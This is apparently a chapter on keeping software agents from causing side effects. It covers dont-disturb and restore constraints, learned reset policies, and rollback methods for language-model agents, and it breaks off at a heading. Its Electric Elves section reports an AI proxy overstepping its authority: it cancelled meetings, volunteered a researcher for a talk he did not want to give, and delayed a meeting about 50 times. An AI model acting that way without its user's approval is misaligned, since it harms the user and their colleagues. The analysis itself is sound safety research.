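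Meanwhile the group turned to the Web, where more of the information its agents needed was becoming available. It built MetaCrawler, which sends a query to several search engines at once, and Ahoy!, which finds people's home pages. *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web* (Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld, 1997) describes ShopBot, which looks up a product at a dozen online stores and lists the prices. In a trial with seven people, those who used ShopBot took about 13 minutes to price four programs, compared with about 58 minutes for those who had only the browser's search tools.

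This change removed most of the hazard to the user's files, because a tool that only searches and reports has no command that could delete them. The group achieved this by building agents that could do less, without having to solve the planning problem.

Some risks to other people remained. ShopBot learns how a store works by filling in its search forms with test queries. Doorenbos and colleagues limited how many pages it could fetch while looking for these forms, to avoid overloading the site. They also found that three of eight stores had blocked BargainFinder, a similar agent built elsewhere. ShopBot skips forms that ask for a name, address and telephone number because they are unlikely to be search forms, which incidentally makes it less likely to submit an order or registration by mistake.

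ShopBot's errors were also easier to catch. It could not tell an upgrade from the full product, and since upgrades cost less, they appeared near the top of its list. ShopBot left the purchase to the shopper, so she could notice the mistake before paying.

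## The dont-disturb constraint

Weld and Etzioni write their main constraint as dont-disturb(*C*), where *C* is a logical condition. The agent must never make *C* false where it was true at the start, even if this puts the user's goal out of reach. Their example is a rule against deleting files that have no copy on tape. In the fluents of the disk domain, the rule is

dont-disturb(on-tape(*f*) or exists(*f*)).

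Because *f* can be any file, the condition has one instance per file. All three instances are true at the start, since all three files exist.

The formal definition compares states. Let *W*₀ describe the world at the start, and let *W*ⱼ describe it after the plan's *j*-th action. A sequence of *n* actions satisfies the constraint if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every substitution θ,

if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *C*θ.

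A substitution replaces the variables with particular objects, so *C*θ is a single instance, such as "paper.tex is on tape or exists". The symbol ⊨ means that the description on the left guarantees the condition on the right. If a plan does not fix the order of its steps, every order it permits must satisfy the constraint.

The test applies after each action, so the agent cannot violate the condition even temporarily. For example, deleting log.old and then retrieving it from tape would violate dont-disturb(exists(*f*)), although every file exists at the end. The weaker restore constraint applies only to the final state.

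### The initial state as reference point

A dont-disturb constraint requires only that the agent not add violations of a condition. Weld and Etzioni give the example of a condition that all of Gore's files be read-protected. If his .plan file is already readable by other users at the start, the agent need not protect it. An ordinary behavioural constraint, such as "always" in the later planning language PDDL3, requires the condition to hold throughout a period, whatever the world was like beforehand.

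Ordinary constraints can contradict one another. For example, on a disk that contains any files, an agent cannot keep every file both compressed and uncompressed. Weld and Etzioni point out that detecting such contradictions is undecidable in general. A user could demand that any sentence of first-order logic hold throughout the plan. The agent can comply only if the sentence is true in some possible world, and logicians proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every sentence. In a small finite domain like the toy disk, a program could check every state, though this might take a long time.

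Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because an agent that does nothing makes no condition false and so satisfies them all. The constraints never conflict, so nobody has to rank them against each other. Asimov's First Law can be impossible to satisfy because it also forbids allowing harm through inaction. If two people are in danger and a robot can reach only one, the robot breaks the law whatever it does.

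A consistent set of constraints can still be useless. Suppose a user writes dont-disturb(compressed(*f*)) and later adds dont-disturb(not compressed(*f*)). Together they forbid the softbot to compress or decompress any file, so it can no longer compress data.csv to free space. Because the constraints are consistent, the user gets no error message.

Weld and Etzioni write such a freeze as a single constraint, dont-disturb(*P*(*x*) and not *P*(*x*)), and say it forbids any change to the truth of *P*. Under their definition, however, this constraint permits everything, because a contradiction is false of every object at the start and so there is no true instance to protect. The freeze needs two separate constraints, dont-disturb(*P*(*x*)) and dont-disturb(not *P*(*x*)).

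More sensible conjunctions have the same problem. Suppose someone writes dont-disturb(read-protected(*f*) and on-tape(*f*)), and paper.tex is read-protected but not on tape. The conjunction is false for paper.tex at the start, so the agent may make the file readable to everyone. Splitting the condition into two constraints prevents this.

### The violation function and the four repairs

The planner enforces the constraints by checking each action before adding it to the plan. For every effect *E* of the action and every condition *C*, it calculates violation(*E*, *C*), the circumstances in which *E* would make *C* false.

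| Effect *E* | Condition *C* | violation(*E*, *C*) |
|---|---|---|
| space | on-tape(f) or exists(f) | false: no conflict is possible |
| not exists(paper.tex) | exists(f) | true: the effect always breaks the condition |
| not exists(paper.tex) | on-tape(f) or exists(f) | not on-tape(paper.tex) |

In the last row, deleting paper.tex breaks the condition only if the file has no copy on tape. Unless the result is "false", the planner has to use one of four repairs.

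The planner can disavow the problem if the effect was already true in the initial state. For example, a softbot that creates a temporary file may later delete it, because the file did not exist when the plan began.

If the harmful effect is conditional, the planner can confront it by making its condition false before the action runs. For example, it can rename an older file called mary before running "mv paul mary". Planners already used this technique to protect their own subgoals. In *UCPOP*, Penberthy and Weld describe a planner that has to take a dictionary to the office in a briefcase and leave a paycheck at home. The paycheck is in the briefcase, and moving the briefcase moves everything inside it. The planner therefore adds the subgoal that the paycheck not be in the briefcase, and achieves it by taking the paycheck out first. Their program solved this problem in under 0.7 seconds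 after considering about a dozen partial plans.

Evasion uses the alternatives in the constraint. If the violation function returns a formula *R*, the planner ensures that *R* is false after the action. It uses goal regression to work out what must be true before the action to guarantee this, and adds the result as a subgoal. For rm(paper.tex), *R* is "not on-tape(paper.tex)". Deleting a file from disk doesn't affect the tape, so the copy must be on tape before the deletion.

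Confrontation requires a condition to hold before the action, while evasion requires it to hold afterwards. The difference matters for a command that copies a file to tape and deletes it in one step. Evasion requires no extra work here, because the command itself puts the file on tape.

If none of these repairs is possible, the planner must refuse to add the action and backtrack to look for another way to achieve the subgoal. It may also refuse when evasion is available.

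A causal link protects a condition only between two steps, so the usual repair for a threatened link is to move the threatening action before or after that interval. Moving the action does not repair a violation of a dont-disturb constraint, because the constraint covers the whole plan.

Weld and Etzioni credit Luria's work on goal conflict as a precursor. Luria's planner, KIP, looked up likely conflicts in an expert's list, while the violation function derives them from the descriptions of the actions. A planner that uses the function can therefore find a conflict that nobody listed, as long as the action's description includes the harmful effect.

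### The disk domain under the constraint

The user asks for *space*, and the constraint is dont-disturb(on-tape(*f*) or exists(*f*)). If the planner first considers rm(paper.tex), as it did in the original story, the violation function returns "not on-tape(paper.tex)". The planner can repair this only by evasion or refusal, because it cannot disavow the deletion of a file that existed at the start, or confront an effect that is unconditional.

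To evade the violation, the planner adds the subgoal that on-tape(paper.tex) be true when the deletion runs, and chooses backup(paper.tex) to achieve it. The backup requires the file to exist, and deleting the file first would prevent that, so ordinary threat detection places the backup before the deletion. The plan is then backup(paper.tex), rm(paper.tex).

If the planner refuses instead, it drops rm(paper.tex) and looks for another action that makes *space* true. It may find rm(log.old), for which the violation function returns "not on-tape(log.old)". This condition is false because log.old has been on tape from the start, so the planner evades the violation without adding a step, and the plan is the single command rm(log.old). If the planner had tried compress(data.csv), the function would have returned "false", because neither compression nor free space conflicts with the constraint.

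In this domain, the constraint amounts to an extra precondition. All three files exist at the start and no action erases the tape, so the planner would behave the same way if rm(*f*) required on-tape(*f*). Weld and Etzioni note more generally that safe planning can be formulated as a standard planning problem, so a softbot's designer can keep an existing planner and its search methods.

The constraint does not rank the four safe plans that it leaves, so whether the planner evades or refuses depends on its search strategy.

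### Cost of checking and cost of search

One call to the violation function takes time proportional to *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of individual effects of the action and *c* is the size of the constraint. The command rm(paper.tex) has two effects, and the tape constraint mentions two fluents, so the planner makes about four comparisons. Weld and Etzioni therefore claim that an agent can detect potential harm in polynomial time.

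They measure *c* after rewriting the constraint in conjunctive normal form, a list of clauses joined by "and" in which each clause is made of alternatives joined by "or". The tape rule is already in this form, but converting other rules can make them much longer. For example, "At least one of ten backup drives is both mounted and readable" mentions 20 fluents, but its converted form has 1,024 clauses with ten fluents each, or 10,240 mentions in all. The check is fast for the short rules a user would probably write, but it is not guaranteed to be fast for every rule that is short in ordinary notation.

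Repairing the plan also takes time. Refusal takes constant time, disavowal takes time proportional to the size of the initial state, and confrontation takes time proportional to the size of the effect's condition. Evasion takes as long as the goal regression. These times cover only revising the plan, and carrying out the repair may take much longer. For example, the command "rm *", which deletes every file in a directory, has one general effect that the planner can check almost as quickly as a single deletion, but evading it would mean backing up every file.

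Weld and Etzioni could not predict how the constraints would affect the number of plans the planner has to examine. Refusal removes options, which may speed up the search. But it can also remove all the short solutions and force the planner to search much deeper, or even forever. Planning is intractable in the worst case even without these constraints, so the planner may still be slow even if it can check them quickly.

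The search for a safe plan may never end, which also affects when a softbot can refuse a request. To be certain that no safe plan exists, the planner has to rule out every alternative, and there may be infinitely many. In practice, a designer would have to set a time limit, after which the softbot could report only that it had found no safe plan, not that none exists.

The method can also miss safe plans when the planner postpones a choice. A partial-order planner may add rm(*f*) before choosing a file for *f*. If a constraint protects only paper.tex, whether the deletion violates it depends on that later choice. The violation function may then be overly cautious, causing the planner to reject an action that would have been harmless with the right file. Every plan that passes is still safe. Weld and Etzioni believe that fixing this would make the function take exponential time in the worst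 case.

### The case against the alternatives

A utility function could rate losing a thesis as far worse than compressing a data file, but Weld and Etzioni rejected utility functions because the agent may have to examine every plan to find the best one. Their agent is "satisficing", meaning it accepts any plan that reaches the goal and obeys the constraints. They acknowledge that their constraints are less expressive than a utility function, but argue that standard planning algorithms can handle them more easily.

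This objection applies to searching for the best plan, but an agent with a utility function could also satisfice, by stopping at the first plan whose utility exceeds some threshold. It could still distinguish between losing a thesis and losing a log file, which dont-disturb cannot do unless someone writes separate conditions for them. However, the user would have to supply values for a great many states, whereas the tape rule takes one line.

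Klassen and colleagues have since translated the task of minimising side effects into a planning problem with action costs, which an existing cost-optimising planner can solve. Optimisation can still be slow, but that is no longer a reason to dismiss the approach outright.

Weld and Etzioni also rejected proofs in temporal logic, which can express conditions about any moment or period, because they considered such proofs intractable, though elegant. They judged two planners that accept goals about periods of time, including Penberthy and Weld's ZENO, too inefficient for their purposes, but they give no timings to support this.

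A third approach is to use a reactive agent, which responds directly to its current situation without planning. Its designer could try to engineer its responses so that none causes damage. Weld and Etzioni object that the designer would have to do this for every goal the agent might pursue, and a general-purpose softbot has a great many. They also object that users differ about what counts as harm, so each might need a differently engineered agent. With dont-disturb, a new user can write a new condition without changing the planner.

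This last argument is the most durable of the three because it does not depend on the speed of computers. It also shows that dont-disturb is "domain-independent", as Weld and Etzioni call it, because all the knowledge about files, tapes and theses is in *C*, which somebody else has to supply.

### Faults in the condition

The tape rule does not stop the planner from emptying a file that has no backup. In a Unix shell, the command "> paper.tex" cuts the file to zero bytes but leaves its name in the directory. Suppose the disk domain has a similar action, empty(*f*), which makes *space* true and leaves exists(*f*) true. The violation function finds no conflict, so the planner may empty paper.tex without making a backup, and the author loses the same contents she would have lost if the file had been deleted.

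The remedy depends on what the model contains. If it has a fluent intact(*f*), meaning that the file still has its contents, and the description of empty(*f*) lists making this fluent false as an effect, only the condition is wrong. Changing it to dont-disturb(on-tape(*f*) or intact(*f*)) solves the problem, provided that deletion also makes intact(*f*) false. If the model has no such fluent, no condition in its language can protect the file's contents. Requiring action descriptions to list every effect doesn't help, because they can list only effects that have a fluent.

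A tape copy can also be out of date. Suppose log.old was copied to tape last month and the user has added to it since. The fluent on-tape(log.old) is still true, so the planner may delete the file, and the newer entries are lost.

One way to prevent both losses is to protect contents instead of files. Let *v* be a particular piece of content, such as today's text of the paper, and write

dont-disturb(disk-holds(*v*) or tape-holds(*v*)).

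The planner would now have to copy the text of paper.tex to tape before emptying the file, because emptying it would remove the text from the disk. Deleting log.old would require a new backup, because the tape holds only last month's version. The rule would also cover a request to replace a string in many Lisp programs, which destroys no file but can ruin all of them. The softbot would have to save the old version of each program before changing it.

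In this version, the person who describes the commands must also specify which ones preserve contents and which change them. Golden reported that the Internet Softbot's language never represented copying cleanly. The softbot would also have to save every trivial version of every file it edits, unless that person adds exceptions.

These are faults in the formula or in the model behind it. Dont-disturb enforces the condition it receives, so a better condition or a richer set of fluents gives better protection. The faults still matter in practice because the planner gives no warning when a condition is too weak.

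### Faults in the method

The definition can also fail to protect files that did not exist at the start. Suppose the user asks the softbot to clear a directory and saves a new file there, notes.txt, while it is working. At the start notes.txt neither existed nor had a copy on tape, so its instance of the tape rule was false and the definition does not protect it. If the softbot then runs "rm *", it deletes the notes without violating the constraint.

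This feature is useful if nobody else changes the world, because the only new files are then the softbot's own, and it can delete its temporary files without backing them up. Protection also carries over from one command to the next. The next command uses its own initial state as the reference point, and everything the constraint protected during the previous command is still true then. Files created in the meantime also gain protection.

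A designer could cover new files by adding a fluent lost(*f*), which becomes true when someone destroys *f* and no copy exists, and then writing dont-disturb(not lost(*f*)). No file is lost before it exists, so the condition is true of notes.txt from the start. This rule would also protect the softbot's own temporary files, so the designer would need to add an exception for those. The planner also has to know about the new file. Weld and Etzioni's method builds on Penberthy and Weld's planner, which assumes a fixed set of objects that no action can create or destroy. A softbot in a shared directory would have to update its list of files and repeat the check just before it runs the command.

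The disavowal rule has a more technical fault. As Weld and Etzioni state it, the planner may add an action if its harmful effect was already true at the start. This is correct for a condition with a single fluent but can fail for a condition with alternatives, such as their tape rule.

Suppose the disk domain also has an action erase(*f*), which removes a file's copy from the tape. The user asks for *space* and also wants no copy of her unpublished paper.tex on tape at the end. The planner could produce this plan:

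1. backup(paper.tex)
2. rm(paper.tex)
3. erase(paper.tex)

The deletion is allowed because a copy is on tape at that moment. The erasure makes on-tape(paper.tex) false, which would break the tape rule because the file is no longer on disk. But on-tape(paper.tex) was also false at the start, so the planner may disavow the effect. The finished plan achieves both parts of the goal but destroys the paper.

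The formal definition rules this plan out, since "paper.tex is on tape or exists" was true at the start and is false at the end. The mistake is in the repair, which checks the single effect instead of the whole condition. The planner should disavow an effect only if that instance of *C* was already false at the start. Weld and Etzioni use this test in their procedure for restore constraints, so the correction is small. With it, the planner would have to reject the erasure after the deletion and could compress data.csv instead.

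### A changing world and incomplete knowledge

Weld and Etzioni do not claim to have found the right way to formalise the First Law. They say the most important open question is how to relax the assumptions of a static world and complete information. Relaxing either assumption exposes a gap in the definition.

The verbal definition of dont-disturb forbids the agent's own actions from making *C* false, but the formula only compares states, regardless of who changed them. The two versions agree when only the agent changes the world. But if Sam deletes data.csv, which has no copy, while the softbot is backing up paper.tex, the tape rule becomes false for data.csv. The softbot's plan then fails the formal test, although the softbot did nothing wrong. Klassen and colleagues make a related point about plans that keep the world close to its initial state. An agent with that aim would resist changes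 made by other people, but the problem is barely noticeable in classical planning, which excludes other actors. The choice of baseline became a central issue in later work on penalties for side effects.

Incomplete information weakens the constraint. The definition protects an instance of *C* only if the initial description guarantees that it is true, so, taken literally, it allows a softbot to delete more when it knows less. For example, if the softbot has never listed Sam's directory, its description does not guarantee that Sam's file thesis.tex exists, or that there is a copy on tape, so the formula does not protect the file.

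A safer definition would consider every world compatible with what the agent knows. In one of those worlds, thesis.tex exists and has no copy, so deleting everything in Sam's directory would violate the rule. The softbot would have to list the directory or make a backup first. This protects files the softbot has never seen, but the number of possible worlds doubles with each unknown fluent, and 20 unknown fluents give more than a million.

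### No trade-offs

A hard constraint treats every violation as unacceptable. Suppose the tape drive is broken, the disk is nearly full and a week-long experiment will fail unless the softbot frees some space. If it can do so only by deleting a core dump that has no copy, the tape rule forbids the deletion, just as it would forbid deleting a thesis. The user could write an exception for core dumps, but she would have to think of it before the experiment was at risk.

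Weld and Etzioni ask whether an agent could handle trade-offs without computationally intensive decision-theoretic techniques, but don't answer the question. Their discussion of thrift shows why it is hard. Some tasks legitimately use up resources, so a rule against all consumption would be too strict. They suggest a "min-consume" constraint, telling the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible. However, the agent may have to examine every plan that achieves the goal to find the thriftiest one. They objected to utility functions for the same reason.

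## The restore constraint and cleaning up after a task

A user who asks a softbot to print a compressed file won't mind if the softbot uncompresses it first, as long as the file ends up compressed again. The constraint dont-disturb(compressed(*f*)) would forbid even this temporary change. Weld and Etzioni therefore define a weaker constraint, restore(*C*), which applies only to the plan's final state. They call an agent "tidy" if it is guaranteed to respect all its restore constraints. Household examples include hanging up phones and closing drawers.

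Let *G* be the goal and *W*ₙ the state after the plan's last action. The plan satisfies restore(*C*) if, for every substitution θ,

if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *W*ₙ ⊨ *C*θ or *G* ⊨ not *C*θ.

The last part makes an exception for the goal. If the user asks the softbot to delete log.old, the goal is for exists(log.old) to be false, so restore(exists(*f*)) does not require the softbot to bring the file back. As with dont-disturb, a file that somebody had uncompressed before the command can stay uncompressed.

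### Why tidiness yields to orders

Dont-disturb constraints outrank the user's goal, and the goal outranks restore constraints. Weld and Etzioni consider a command that the agent can carry out only by leaving one file uncompressed. They choose to have the agent assume that the command overrides the user's background wish for tidiness, rather than refuse.

They offer this as an intuition, but the consequences of each mistake support it. If a softbot wrongly leaves a file uncompressed, the user can compress it herself in a few seconds. If it wrongly refuses to print, she has no printout. If it wrongly deletes her thesis, nobody can undo the damage, so wrongly refusing to delete does less harm.

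All three levels can matter in one plan. Suppose the softbot frees space by copying paper.tex to tape and deleting it from disk, and the user also wants the tape left as it was. Tidying the tape would destroy the only copy, which the tape rule from the previous section, a dont-disturb constraint, forbids, so the copy stays.

The formula for restore is narrower than this ranking, because it allows a mess only if the goal logically requires it. The goal *space* does not mention compression, so under the formula a softbot that compresses data.csv violates restore(not compressed(*f*)), even if that is the only way to free space. Weld and Etzioni still want the softbot to obey the order. The goal takes priority mainly because their planning procedure drops any cleanup it cannot achieve.

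### Planning in two phases

In the first phase, the planner looks for a safe plan that reaches the goal and ignores tidiness. In the second, it uses the violation function to compare the effects of the plan's actions with each restore constraint. If an effect would break an instance of the constraint's condition that was true at the start, the planner adds that instance as a goal for the end of the plan, but it adds nothing for instances that were already false. For example, if a command uncompresses a whole directory, the planner adds one cleanup goal for each file that was compressed at the start.

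The planner then extends the plan to meet the cleanup goals. When it runs out of ways to meet one of them, it drops that goal and tries the next.

For the printing request, for example, suppose data.csv is compressed at the start and the disk domain has an extra action, print(*f*), which needs the file to exist and be uncompressed. The constraint is restore(compressed(*f*)).

1. Phase one produces uncompress(data.csv), print(data.csv).
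2. In phase two, the planner finds that the first action makes compressed(data.csv) false. This was true at the start, so it becomes a cleanup goal.
3. The planner adds compress(data.csv) to achieve it. Compressing the file between the other two steps would stop it from printing, so ordinary threat detection moves the new action to the end.

The order of the two phases matters because if the planner started with the cleanup goal, the file would already be compressed, and the planner would then have to uncompress it to print it.

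Cleaning up can also make a new mess. Weld and Etzioni give the example of wiping a countertop, which may drop crumbs on a clean floor. The planner therefore applies the same test to every action it adds in phase two, and can plan to sweep the floor afterwards or to catch the crumbs as they fall.

### A mess the planner could have avoided

The procedure does not always find a tidy plan when one exists. In the original disk domain, data.csv is uncompressed and the user asks for *space*. She also has the constraint restore(not compressed(*f*)) because she finds compressed files awkward to read.

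Phase one may choose compress(data.csv). Phase two then adds the goal that data.csv be uncompressed at the end, which only uncompress(data.csv) can achieve. That action needs a compressed file, so it must come after the compression, where it would undo the user's goal by making *space* false again. The planner therefore drops the cleanup goal and leaves data.csv compressed. Phase one could instead have chosen rm(log.old), which would have freed the space without touching data.csv, and log.old has a copy on tape.

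This mistake is a nuisance, but the same procedure can do serious damage if a user relies on restore to protect something the agent cannot recover. Suppose the user has no dont-disturb constraint and writes only restore(exists(*f*)). Phase one may choose rm(paper.tex). Phase two then tries to bring the file back, finds no tape copy, and gives up. Compressing data.csv would have kept every file, but the planner did not consider this difference when it chose rm. A condition that the agent cannot re-establish therefore needs dont-disturb instead of restore.

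Weld and Etzioni note the obvious fix of having the planner go back and revise phase one when phase two fails. In the disk domain this would require little search, because only four single commands free space. In a larger domain the planner might have to go through every way of achieving the goal, and try to clean up after each, before concluding that some mess was unavoidable.

### Why they expected cleanup to be easy

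The problem did not arise in the cases Weld and Etzioni investigated. For example, a softbot that searches compressed mail files for an old message can easily compress them again. Weld and Etzioni give two explanations for this.

One explanation is that most actions have inverses, as compress does. This is plausible for a count of actions, but much less reassuring for a count of losses, since the commands that worry users most, such as rm, are the ones without inverses. (Later planning research defines reversibility formally.)

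The other explanation is a conjecture that cleanup goals rarely interfere with one another, so the planner can usually meet them in any order without undoing earlier work. If both explanations hold, the extra planning grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan. But if a cleanup goal is unachievable, the planner may search forever for a way to meet it, so it needs a time limit here too.

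Weld and Etzioni also point out that people have made many environments easy to keep tidy, for instance by installing dishwashers or writing reversible commands. Hammond, Converse and Grass called this stabilization in *The stabilization of environments* (1995). Hammond had already asked in *Learning and Enforcement* (1990) how an agent could impose order on its surroundings to make its planning and learning more effective. In *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* (1991), Hammond and Converse argued that an agent that stays in one environment for a long time can create and maintain regularities as well as discover them.

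Agre and Horswill's *Lifeworld Analysis* gives household examples, such as keeping a stock of food in the pantry and putting the hammer back where it belongs. These habits save effort because the agent keeps meeting the same few situations and can reuse the same routines.

Unlike restore, stabilization serves the agent's own later convenience and aims at a standard arrangement, regardless of how the agent found things. A stabilizing softbot might compress every archive on the disk, including one that Sam had left open. Under a restore constraint, it would leave Sam's archive as it was.

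Agre and Horswill's formal definition of a tool helps explain when cleanup is easy. They observe that people can reset almost any tool to a normal state unless they have broken it, and they define a tool, roughly, as something an agent can return to its ready state without altering anything else. A screwdriver meets this condition, but the compression of data.csv does not, because reversing it also changes *space*. This is why cleanup in the disk domain conflicts with the goal.

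### Thrift

Cleaning up cannot reverse every change. A cook can wash the pan after making an omelette but cannot put the eggs back, so it makes sense to use no more eggs than the omelette needs. Weld and Etzioni suggested a min-consume constraint for this purpose, but it may force the agent to examine every plan.

The extra work comes from comparing plans, as the disk domain shows. Suppose tape is scarce, the tape rule is in force and the planner has found backup(data.csv), rm(data.csv). It can check from this plan alone that the file survives on tape, but not whether another plan would use less tape. If it finds rm(log.old), which uses no tape, it can stop, because no plan can use less. But if log.old had no copy and the compress command were missing, every plan would use some tape, and the planner would have to compare them.

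The planner could save time by discarding any unfinished plan that already uses more tape than the best complete plan so far. This often helps, but in the worst case almost all the plans remain. With a fixed limit, such as "use at most 100 megabytes of tape", the planner can check each plan on its own instead of comparing it with others. But somebody has to choose the limit, and the softbot will refuse reasonable requests if it is too low and may waste tape if it is too high.

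### Learned resets

Weld and Etzioni's planner can look up the inverse of an action because somebody has described every action in advance. A robot that learns by trial and error has no such descriptions. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and improves its policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action. The agent usually needs thousands of attempts at a task, and outside simulation a person often has to put everything back between attempts.

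In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a forward policy to attempt the task and a reset policy to then try to return the world to its starting condition. The agent learns a function *Q*reset(*s*, *a*), which estimates how well the reset policy would do if the agent took action *a* in state *s*. In the simplest case, where a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, the function estimates the probability that the reset will succeed.

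Before carrying out the forward policy's chosen action, the program compares this estimate with a threshold, *Q*min. If the estimate is too low, the program discards the action and runs the reset policy instead, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an early abort. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, the program prompts a person to do a "hard" reset.

This check addresses the failure in the two-phase planner because the agent considers cleanup before each action. In one small grid world, the agent could succeed by reaching either of two goals, but it could never leave one of them. The forward policy treated the two goals as equally good, just as phase one treats compress(data.csv) and rm(log.old). The early aborts kept the agent away from the goal it could not leave. The method assumes that at least one way of succeeding is reversible, which would not hold for a softbot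 that could free space only by deleting an uncopied file.

Hard resets fell considerably in simulation. In another grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut them by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated arm learned to push a puck to a target with half as many hard resets as ordinary training, though it learned somewhat more slowly. A simulated running "cheetah" that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many as ordinary training and ended with a substantially higher reward, probably because it spent less time stuck at the bottom. Eysenbach and colleagues ran each of these simulated-robot experiments with five random seeds and took the median over the seeds that solved the task. In most experiments all five did, but leaving out failures could make the other results look better.

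Early in training, an agent using this method cannot predict which states are irreversible, and it learns to avoid a dangerous state only after it has been in that state or a similar one. This limit matters more for safety than for convenience. By contrast, a planner with a correct description of rm does not have to delete a file to learn that deletion is permanent. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass does more harm than pushing a block out of reach.

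A learned reset also undoes the task so that the robot can practise again. Outside practice, undoing the task would be a fault, known as offsetting in later work on side-effect penalties.

Researchers have since found other ways to avoid manual resets, and *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes several of them. One group chose tasks so that the end of one serves as the start of another. MEDAL++ learns task and undo behaviours together, and in Robot-Trains-Robot a second robot resets the scene for a humanoid. In *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024), an existing agent that learns a model of how its actions change the world needed only minor changes to outperform a leading method designed for learning without resets.

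More recently, language models have begun to write the reset procedure. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents receive a description of a robot's task and write a program that restores the scene. For a robot that practises inserting a graphics card into a motherboard, the program locates the card's slot, grips the card, pulls it out and carries it to a parking position. A person can read this program before the robot runs it, much as they could read a softbot's cleanup plan. They would learn very little from reading a learned reset policy, because it is a neural network.

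### Snapshots and undo logs for language-model agents

Unlike a robot, an agent that works on a computer can save the state before it acts and load it again later. A snapshot copies the whole state. An undo log records only what each action changed and the previous value. A transaction groups several operations so that either all of them take effect or none does. All three let an agent return to an earlier state even if its actions have no inverses. For example, an agent can reverse rm(paper.tex) by restoring a snapshot of the disk taken before the deletion.

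A language-model agent's state includes both the files and the model's context, which is the running record of the conversation and its commands. If a system restores only the files, the model may act on changes that no longer exist. Restoring both without keeping any other record may lead the model to repeat the mistake that made the rollback necessary. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the context and the environment together but keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) similarly separates the abandoned attempt's state from knowledge worth keeping.

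Few researchers had measured how well such recovery works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, found 27 that dealt with rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded, how much state it lost or what resources it required.

*EvoUndo* (2026) reports figures for a difficult case in which the agent must undo one change and keep a later one. The changes were to the agent's harness, the software around the language model. Each method was tested on 300 tasks in which the two changes affected different parts of the harness and 300 in which they affected the same part.

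| Method | Different parts | Same part | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot | 0% | 0% | 1,165 bytes |
| Snapshot of only the values the first change touched | 100% | 53.0% | 178 bytes |
| Undo program written by a language model | 81.0% | 43.7% | 394 bytes |

The full snapshot fails by design, because restoring it erases the later change too. This would be a serious fault on a shared disk. If a softbot compresses data.csv and Sam then saves notes.txt, restoring the earlier snapshot brings back the old data.csv and deletes Sam's notes. The narrower snapshot works much like an undo log and would leave the notes alone, but if Sam has edited data.csv, restoring its old contents may discard his edit. The undo programs, which the paper proposed, never succeeded on a task where the narrower snapshot failed.

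Recovery is easier when the agent only has to go back a single step. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) tested what to do when a tool fails partway through a task, such as when a service limits requests. Its rollback returns the conversation and the tools to the start of the interrupted turn. After each type of late failure, "warm" rollback led to a correct result for 27 of 30 goals and "cold" rollback for 29 of 30. These rates measure how often the agent finished the job after an interruption, not how often it could repair damage it had done itself.

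The same experiments compared eight ways to recover from failure by the energy each used per successful goal. A framework that always used warm rollback would use on average 6.5% more energy than one that chose the method needing the least energy for each failure. One that always did a warm restart of the task from the beginning would use 18.7% more. Comparing a short list of methods in advance is a practical way to save energy because it avoids the exhaustive search that made min-consume unattractive.

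Restoring a snapshot can't undo effects outside the system it covers. If an agent emails paper.tex to the wrong person, the recipient still has the paper after the disk is restored. The restore may even make matters worse by deleting the sent message, which is the sender's record of the mistake. Payments and posts on public websites can't be undone this way either.

The agent can compensate for some of these effects, for example by requesting a refund or sending a correction. Database designers call a sequence of steps with such compensating actions a saga. According to *Always-On Agents*, Chang and Geng brought this method to planning with language models in 2025. A compensating action rarely restores the earlier state exactly. For example, a correction adds a second email, and the recipient still remembers the first.

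*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying irreversible actions before an updated agent goes into service and controlling them more strictly. In Weld and Etzioni's terms, these actions need dont-disturb constraints, because a restore constraint would let the agent send an email and then give up on retrieving it. If the task requires an email, the agent can hold it in an outbox until every other step has succeeded. The agent can then roll back at any point before sending, but this doesn't help if the address is wrong.

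## Safety constraints in the Electric Elves agents

Weld and Etzioni assumed that every action has a predictable outcome, and their constraints allowed no trade-offs. Neither the assumption nor the strict constraints suited Electric Elves, a system built around 2000 by a group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, because its agents dealt with people all day. The system gave each member of the group a software proxy called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant.

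If a user was running late, her Friday could reschedule the meeting and notify the other Fridays, which notified their users. Rescheduling could waste the time of people who had never given her Friday an order. Friday could also volunteer her for a presentation, order her lunch and post her location on a web page. It contacted her through a dialog box on her workstation, a handheld computer or a mobile phone.

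### Errors of the first version

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first Friday learned its user's preferences. At each decision, it recorded about a dozen facts and asked her what she wanted. From these records, a standard learning program called C4.5 built two decision trees, which classify a case by testing one fact after another. One tree chose the action, and the other determined whether Friday should take it without asking.

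If the second tree left a decision to the user, Friday waited indefinitely for her answer while her colleagues sat in the meeting room with no news. The group therefore limited the wait to five minutes, after which Friday acted on its own. This helped, but Friday then made some serious errors when it was used around the clock.

| What a Friday did | Cause |
|---|---|
| Cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director | It over-generalised from its training examples |
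| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | The time limit expired and forced it to choose |
| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | It applied a learned rule correctly, but ignored the nuisance to the others |
| Volunteered Tambe for a presentation he was unwilling to give | It over-generalised, and the time limit expired |

The decision trees did not account for how bad a mistake would be, so Friday could cancel a meeting with the director as readily as a chat with a student. The repeated delays were a different kind of error, because each delay would have been reasonable on its own. A check on single actions would have missed the problem unless it counted the earlier delays.

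### Costs, probabilities and handing over a decision

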